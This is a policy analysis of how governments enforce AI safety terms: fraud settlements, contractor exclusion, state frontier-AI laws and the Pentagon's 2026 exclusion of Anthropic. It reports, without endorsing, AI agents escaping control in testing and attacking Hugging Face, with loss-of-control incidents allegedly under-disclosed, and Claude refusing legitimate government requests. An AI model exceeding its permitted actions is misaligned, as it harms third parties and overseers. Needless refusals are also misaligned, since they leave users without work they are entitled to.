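Air bags and green buildings both existed before governments started buying them. American carmakers had sold about 10,000 cars with air bags in the mid-1970s, and Mercedes had delivered more than 1,100 in Europe by 1981. A government order can help move such a product from trial production to general sale. It is much less likely to produce something nobody knows how to make, unless the government also pays for years of research, as it did with weapons. AI developers already know how to keep detailed logs and warn customers before they change a model. But an agency cannot get proof that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour by adding a clause to a contract, because developers do not know how to produce that proof.

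The feature also has to be cheap enough for other customers to want it. The government paid $1,050 for each driver-side air bag, while the Transportation Department estimated that bags for the whole front seat would cost no more than $320 in mass production. Ordinary buyers mostly refused to pay $815. A software feature such as Microsoft's free logs costs little to extend to every customer. But if a safeguard makes a model slower or less useful, customers face that drawback every time they use the model.

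Buyers also need to be able to tell whether they have received the feature. GSA's contract required Ford's air bags to pass tests before delivery, and NHTSA checked the results against federal safety standards. A buyer can easily check whether a building has a LEED certificate, but LEED points reward design more than measured energy use, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. A purchasing rule based on an AI safety certificate could likewise increase certification faster than it improves safety.

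If a safeguard is possible but no developer sells it yet, an agency could pay the extra cost itself, as NHTSA did for air bags in 5,000 cars, which cost about $5 million. GSA's dollar agreements included no money for such safeguards, and its newer agreements charge agencies only for the models they use.

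## Enforcing safety terms: fraud cases, exclusion from contracts, and state AI laws

A provider that has accepted a safety term may still break it. The mildest remedy is for the agency to withhold payment until the provider fixes the problem. The agency can also end the contract and, if the provider is at fault, charge it the extra cost of buying elsewhere. Beyond that, the Justice Department can sue the provider for fraud, and an agency can exclude it from new contracts across the government.

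An agency can withhold payment or end a contract only if it can do without the service, at least for a while. In a fraud suit, the Justice Department can make the provider pay while the agency keeps using the product. In the worked example, a locked-in agency's provider would comply only if it faced a penalty from outside the contract, and a fraud suit is one of the few such penalties available under American law.

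### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to deal with dishonest suppliers. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), so a company can be liable for a false statement it made without checking.

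Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. They filed 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care accounted for $5.7 billion of that year's settlements and judgments.

A company that bills the government while knowing it has not met its contract's security rules may be violating the False Claims Act. In October 2021 the Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to pursue such companies, along with those that knowingly fail to report security breaches. The department still brings these cases, though it no longer uses the initiative's name. Mayer Brown counted 15 settlements by March 2026, and at least four more followed. Nine settlements in fiscal 2025 brought in $52 million, less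 than 1 per cent of the government's total recoveries under the Act that year.

Most of the companies below settled without any finding of liability, so the breaches are mainly allegations.

| Defendant | Date | Amount | Alleged breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | Nov 2026 | $13.0m | Kept sensitive data in an outside cloud without proper safeguards |
| Health Net Federal Services and Centene | Feb 2025 | $11.2m | Scanned too late for known weaknesses and ignored auditors' warnings |
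| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8m | Sold agencies gene sequencers with insecure software |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9.0m | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4m | Used a system with no security plan for work on 29 defence contracts |
| Johnson Controls | Nov 2026 | $5.0m | Failed to meet security rules in contracts with NASA and three departments |
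| MORSECORP | Mar 2025 | $4.6m | Used an email host without checking its security, and was slow to correct a false security score |
| Verizon | Sept 2023 | $4.1m | Did not fully meet three security requirements for an internet service |
| Honeywell Aerospace | Sept 2026 | $2.0m | Did not meet the required standard on one network |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75m | Gave a software firm with staff in Egypt access to Air Force information |
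| Penn State | Oct 2024 | $1.25m | Lacked required controls and used a cloud that did not meet FedRAMP's standards |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $0.9m | Did not meet security standards in military research |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $0.5m | Gave itself a perfect security score when its true score was below zero |
| Swiss Automation | Dec 2025 | $0.4m | Protected drawings of military parts poorly |

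The Johnson Controls figure comes from Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*, which relays a Justice Department announcement. According to whistleblower.law's *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*, Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019, before the initiative began.

### Do large suppliers pay?

Some of these companies would be very hard to replace. Raytheon is one of the five big contractors left after the mergers of the 1990s, and Aerojet Rocketdyne makes engines for many American missiles. The Justice Department recovered money from both while the Pentagon kept buying from them, so the government's dependence on a supplier does not make that supplier immune from enforcement.

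But the amounts were small for companies of this size. Raytheon's parent, RTX, had sales of about $80 billion in 2024, so $8.4 million was less than an hour of sales. Raytheon agreed to pay about fifty times as much, $428 million, over false pricing data and double billing, according to the Justice Department's fact sheet *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*. Auditors can calculate the loss from an overcharge, but it is much harder to say what the government lost because a company had no security plan, especially if nobody broke in.

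No hyperscaler or leading AI developer is in the table. Verizon comes closest, because its service connected agencies to the internet. The cloud companies may have kept their promises better. Whistleblowers' suits also stay secret while the government investigates, so there may be cases that aren't public yet. With about twenty settlements in five years, the absence of three or four companies could easily be chance.

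In the worked example, the provider saved 8 by secretly ignoring the safety condition. If the government's loss was also 8, triple damages would be 24. But defendants often settle for only about twice the loss, according to Crowell & Moring's *Civil Cyber-Fraud Settlement Highlights Potential for Cooperation Credit*. At a settlement of 16, cheating would be profitable unless the provider expected the government to catch it more than half the time. If a court decided instead that the whole service was worthless without the condition, triple damages on the price of 71.5 would be about 215, and even a 4 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

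Triple damages would be very small under the agreements that provide AI models to agencies for a dollar. If the government's loss is what it paid, three times the loss is $3. The Act also imposes a separate penalty of thousands of dollars for each false claim, but an agency that pays once a year receives only one invoice, so there would probably be only one penalty per year.

### Finding out about a breach

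Insiders exposed many of these breaches. ILC's former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million of the company's $13 million settlement, as Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. A former director of engineering at Raytheon received $1.5 million, and a former Honeywell employee received $376,000. Each reward was about 18 per cent of the settlement in that case.

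These rewards help with the third test, verification, because employees can see things that a customer cannot. For example, some of a developer's engineers would know if the company had trained a model on an agency's data. If the contract forbade this, one of them could bring a case even if the agency suspected nothing.

Self-reported compliance is much less reliable than independent assessment. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself 110 out of 110 for security, but Defense Department assessors later gave it a negative score, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The department is now introducing outside audits for many contractors that handle sensitive information.

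Whistleblower cases are slow. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, the alleged failures at Raytheon ran from 2015 to 2021, the whistleblower sued in 2021, and the case settled in 2025. An AI developer might have replaced its model several times in those four years. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the government also seldom joins or litigates whistleblowers' cybersecurity suits, so enforcement depends heavily on employees being willing to sue.

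### What the Act does not punish

Brenna Jenny, a Justice Department official, said in January 2026 that the cyber cases are about misrepresentation, "not about data breaches." A company that makes false promises can be liable under the False Claims Act even if nobody attacks it, but it faces little risk under the Act if it is hacked despite meeting its contract. This seems fair, but it also makes a provider safer if it promises little or leaves a reviewer's questions unanswered.

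An agency can also weaken the government's case by continuing to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that breaking a requirement can support a fraud claim only if the requirement was material to the government's decision to pay. If the government knew that a supplier was breaking a rule and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material. An agency that cannot leave its provider is likely to keep paying in this way. FedRAMP similarly approved Microsoft's GCC High despite recording its doubts in writing. A fraud suit does not require the agency to give up the service, but lock-in can still help the provider in court. An agency in this position would do well to object in writing and reserve its rights each time it pays.

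### The Accenture indictment

In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a contractor that sold cloud services to the Army, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies. The indictment does not name the contractor, but Hillmer managed cloud products at Accenture Federal Services during the period the indictment covers. Between March 2020 and November 2021, she allegedly told customers that the cloud product had security controls that were required but missing, and hid the gaps from auditors. Prosecutors say she ignored warnings from a colleague and an outside firm that the product did not meet FedRAMP and Defense Department requirements.

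Hillmer had pleaded not guilty by March 2026, ProPublica reported. Accenture says it found the problem in an internal review, told the government and has co-operated since (ClearanceJobs, 2025).

An individual faces prison in this case, which may worry a product manager more than a fine on the company would. The case also suggests that FedRAMP depends heavily on what providers tell it. The alleged deception lasted 20 months, and Accenture says it came to light because the company looked into the matter itself. If the provider had been less forthcoming, the customer might never have learned of it.

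### Suspension, debarment and Boeing

An agency can exclude a company from new contracts by suspending it temporarily during an investigation or court case, or by debarring it, usually for up to three years. Either decision normally applies to every federal agency, though the company can finish its existing contracts. Federal purchasing rules describe exclusion as a way to protect the government, not to punish. Officials therefore must decide whether the company is trustworthy now, and a company that has dismissed the people responsible for the misconduct and improved its controls can often avoid exclusion.

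The head of an agency can also give an excluded company new work for a compelling reason. The Defense Department's rules give several examples of such reasons, including that no other company can supply the product. The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against the suppliers the government depends on most.

In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units because the company had obtained Lockheed Martin's confidential documents while the two were competing for rocket launches. The Air Force moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed, whose Atlas V rocket could carry the same satellites. It waived the suspension for some work it still wanted from Boeing, then lifted it entirely in March 2005. Two months later the companies announced a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, after which the Air Force could not have punished one by buying launches from the other.

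Boeing's safety failures did not lead to its exclusion from government contracts. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive the Federal Aviation Administration about the aircraft's flight controls. Boeing settled in January 2021 for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the settlement, and the company agreed to plead guilty.

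A conviction would have given agencies clear grounds to debar Boeing, but a judge rejected its plea agreement. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. Boeing had won the contract for the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47, two months earlier.

The Pentagon's need for Boeing does not fully explain why the company escaped exclusion from contracts. The crashes involved airliners, and its fighter units had no part in them. The FAA, whose power over Boeing comes from statute, could be much firmer than Boeing's customers. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. After a panel blew off one in January 2024, it limited production to 38 aircraft a month and kept the limit until October 2025. These orders were expensive for Boeing but did not stop the Air Force from getting its aircraft.

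### Are large contractors excluded less often?

In 2002, the watchdog group POGO found that 43 of the largest federal contractors had paid a total of about $3.4 billion in fines, settlements and other penalties since 1990, but the government had suspended or debarred only one of them, General Electric, for five days. In *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011), the legal scholars Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner argued that companies that paid very large fines for foreign bribery also kept winning government contracts.

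POGO's count does not prove that officials treat large companies more gently for the same offence. A company with thousands of contracts will probably have more violations than one with three, even if both are equally careful. The larger company can also afford lawyers, new managers and a compliance department, which help it show that it is trustworthy now. A small firm may have only one owner, and if he committed the fraud, there is nobody to replace him. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law expert who warned about the dollar chatbots, answered Stevenson and Wagoner in 2012 that "too big to debar" was mostly a slogan, since exclusion was never meant as a punishment.

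A better study would compare large and small contractors that had committed similar offences and taken similar steps to fix the problems. It would also need to separate size from dependence, because an agency could replace a very large consultancy such as Accenture, while a small firm may be the only source of a missile part. If dependence protects suppliers, small firms like that should be excluded less often than other firms of their size.

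The government can also exclude a company from contracts without accusing it of misconduct. A supply-chain risk designation, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic in 2026, is based on a finding that the product endangers national security systems.

### State laws on frontier AI

A developer can avoid a contract term by declining to sell to the government, but it cannot avoid a statute that way. Three American states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day.

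California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

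New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for later violations can reach $3 million.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The developers will need auditors who can get the information they ask for, which the firms that assessed Microsoft's government cloud apparently struggled to do.

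These fines are small for the companies involved. At Anthropic's October run-rate, $1 million is less than seven minutes of revenue. An attorney general could find several violations in one incident, but the fines for any plausible number of them would not threaten a leading developer. The laws probably put more pressure on developers by making them publish safety promises, because a company that publishes its procedures and then ignores them has made a false statement to the public, which older laws punish. An agency could also write the developer's own framework into its contract. If the developer then billed the agency while ignoring the framework, the invoice might be a false claim.

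### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked the platform over two and a half days in July during a cybersecurity test. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

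Bonta used California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 may not fit the incident well. It treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so there is very little experience of how states will enforce such laws.

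The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

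California had powers to investigate that no customer has, but it still complains that it learned too little. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, paid for an independent one, told the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The court has not yet ruled. But California can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more documents, whereas FedRAMP could only keep asking Microsoft for its diagrams or refuse approval.

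### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is using old powers in a similar way. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an inquiry begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

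The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without an AI-specific law. It has not accused either company of breaking the law, but its demands show that a government can use legal powers over a developer while buying from it. GSA signed its new ChatGPT agreement in September, while the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI was under way.

### Do governments that rent more legislate less?

A legislature might regulate a company less strictly when its own offices depend on the company's product. At first, the United States seems to fit this pattern. The federal government buys far more AI than any state, but Congress has passed nothing like SB 53, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

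This has other good explanations. Many federal politicians want a single national rule, or fear that regulation would help China catch up. AI companies also lobby in Washington, and would even if the government bought nothing from them.

Other governments do not follow the pattern. The European Union relies heavily on American cloud companies, yet in 2024 it adopted the AI Act, which puts safety duties on developers of the most capable models. Britain rents from the same companies and has no comparable law. California both buys from AI companies and makes laws that govern them. Its largest public university system bought ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students in 2025, and the state still sued OpenAI the following year.

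A handful of governments that differ in many other ways can't show whether reliance on AI providers affects the laws governments pass, and no study appears to have compared the two. Most of the examples also concern chatbots, which a government could replace fairly quickly. A law that might interrupt the cloud service behind a country's taxes or pensions would be a harder case. The closest example on record is the approval of GCC High, where dependence helped change an official decision, but a small review office made that decision, not a legislature.

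## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions

In this case it was the provider, Anthropic, that set limits on how the US military could use its Claude models, and the Pentagon that wanted them removed. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two of the limits, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain in March 2026. Two federal courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

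The fullest public account of the facts is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. Neither side disputed most of what follows.

### What Anthropic prohibited

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Contractors also built Claude into their own products for the military.

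Anthropic protects its commercial models by training them to follow certain values, running software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and making customers agree to a usage policy. It loosened these protections for the military. The monitoring software in Claude Gov could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

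Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, and once it had delivered a model it could not alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon had to test and approve any new version before it could replace an old one. By contrast, SpaceX could restrict Starlink in Ukraine, and Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200, because they ran the services themselves. If the military had broken the rules, Anthropic could have sued or withheld its next model, but only if it had learned of the violation.

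### From autumn 2025 to the deadline

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

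Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, began exchanging emails and draft contract language on 4 December. At a meeting that day, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Lin described this as an offer to be flexible, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The offer may therefore have made the restrictions look worse to the Pentagon than a flat prohibition would have.

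On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly exempt Anthropic without going against Hegseth's written order. Amodei sent detailed proposals on 15 January and wrote that they reflected how the models behaved, not doubts about the military's expertise. He also published a long essay that month calling for limits on AI surveillance and weapons, and newspapers began to report on the talks.

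Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

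At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The talks continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

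### Elected officials or the manufacturer

The government's main argument is democratic: voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor supplying a critical military system while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

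There is also a practical argument. A contract cannot define "mass surveillance" precisely enough for everyone to agree on each case, and a commander may not have time to consult the supplier during an operation.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. Claude might also collect more information about them than its user intended.

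The reliability argument is a convincing reason to listen to the manufacturer, which has seen its models fail in ways a customer may not have. But Anthropic could have warned the military about those failures and left the decision to the military. A prohibition makes sense only if Anthropic doubts that the military would heed the warning, or if Anthropic wants no part in the result. The surveillance argument is an argument for a new law, because without one, Anthropic's contract could protect Americans only from surveillance that used Claude.

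The democratic argument is also incomplete, because it explains why a government might refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but not why it should also stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, so the lawsuits are about the penalty rather than the refusal to buy.

### Exclusion and compulsion

At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept his terms, and to cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. To do this, he would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first.

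The Pentagon's two threats implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Lin took this as evidence that the Pentagon did not actually fear sabotage. The government could reply that a supplier can be essential and untrustworthy at the same time, and that this is the worst kind to depend on. Trump's order is consistent with that reply, since it kept Claude in military use for six months while the Pentagon looked for a replacement.

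Michael's friendly email is harder to explain that way, and so are the government's actions in April. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model.

The two threats also weakened each other. By threatening to compel Anthropic, Hegseth suggested that the Pentagon might not manage without Claude, which made his threat to exclude the company less believable. In 2025, officials had made a similar admission about SpaceX's contracts.

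Compelling Anthropic to help might not have achieved much. The models already on the Pentagon's systems would have kept running whatever Anthropic did. The Pentagon would have needed the company's help mainly with new models, and a legal order cannot easily make reluctant engineers do their best work. Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic, so neither court had to decide whether the Act would have allowed him to.

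### Seven months to replace Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. GSA suspended it on USAi, the chat platform for agencies, on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

The military took much longer. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the targeting programme, had moved "months ago". If the Pentagon kept to Michael's schedule, the move took about seven months.

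That is a rough measure of the technical difficulty. A preliminary injunction from Judge Lin blocked one of the two designations from late March. The Pentagon could still change suppliers, but parts of it may have switched less urgently as a result. No figure for the cost of the change has been published.

The quality of the replacements is also uncertain. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster, but he had led the failed negotiations and so had reason to praise the replacements. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents on GenAI.mil, so the comparison does not show that the new models are worse.

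Contractors bore some of the cost. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and might have to re-engineer products that contained Claude. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. After the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

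Seven months is still fast compared with moving an agency's whole cloud. Anthropic supplied only the model, which ran on other companies' systems, so the Pentagon could keep those systems and run a different model on them. Michael now thinks it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the supplier's terms, because the leading developer may change from month to month. If the Pentagon had had a second model ready in February, it could have stopped using Anthropic's with much less trouble and would have had little reason to mention compulsion.

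### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth's January instruction covers every new Pentagon contract for AI services, so other developers have presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form, though their full contracts are not public.

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and published an excerpt. The agreement permits all lawful uses of the models, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI's limit would therefore loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, whereas Anthropic's would not have.

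OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost. His criticism may be right, but a working safeguard could block a prohibited use or record it, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's safeguards block.

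Google and xAI also have agreements with the Pentagon. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that neither company held out for similar limits. Some of the vendors' staff may have wanted such limits, since employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the uses the company objected to, but rivals were willing to sell on looser terms, so the refusal did not set a limit for the military as a whole.

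### Two supply-chain laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. Both require a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but they differ in ways that affected the lawsuits.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
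| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
| Notice to the company | No specific requirement for advance notice | Required beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
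| Court that ruled | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Neither designation is as broad as Hegseth's announcement of 27 February. Government lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. They also told Lin that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

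### The district court's finding of retaliation

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media a day after Amodei's public refusal. Their posts attacked the company's ideology, and officials had not yet written any assessment of the risk. In the four-page memo he later wrote to assess it, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

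The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept its refusal private. Lin did not believe this. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while giving the company security clearances and praising its work. The government's lawyers had also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed, which implied that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the risk.

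She found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk either, because sabotage is covert and the company had stated its position openly. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government dropped that claim after the company showed that it had no access to models in use. The remaining concern, that a future model might contain a hidden flaw, applies to any developer's model.

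The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The department did not explain to Congress which milder measures it had considered. Lin struck down the designation, Hegseth's ban on dealings between contractors and Anthropic, and several civilian agencies' orders to stop using Claude.

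### The appeals court's decision

The second case went directly to an appeals court, as the 2018 law requires. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

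In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

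Lin had discussed what appear to be some of the same events and considered them much less significant. In Lin's account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

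Lin looked for a reason to suspect sabotage and found none. On the appeals court, Katsas and Rao were more concerned with whether the military could rely on the product, since a model can fail without anyone intending harm. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

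This is a reasonable worry for a military. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests may refuse at a bad moment even if nobody at Anthropic has altered it. But the Pentagon tests each model on realistic tasks before using it, and could reject one that refused too often. It is also doubtful that a developer "manipulates" a product by openly selling it with limits. "Manipulate" is broader than "subvert", but the statute lists it with sabotage and data theft.

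The majority based its free speech ruling on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and talks continued after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Amodei rejected a contract term, so Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). He dismissed Hegseth's insults as poor grounds for judging whether the decision was lawful. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

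Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion violated the First Amendment. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words indicate which threats it meant.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear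 it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but that is a small number to base a forecast on. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, even though Anthropic won in California.

### The three tests, applied to both sides

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth less than a day's sales at its October rate. Exclusion could have cost it far more, because many of its other customers also work for the government. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company told Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to give the court a high estimate, and the injunction shielded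 it from some of the harm. But it refused Hegseth's terms before it knew whether a court would protect it.

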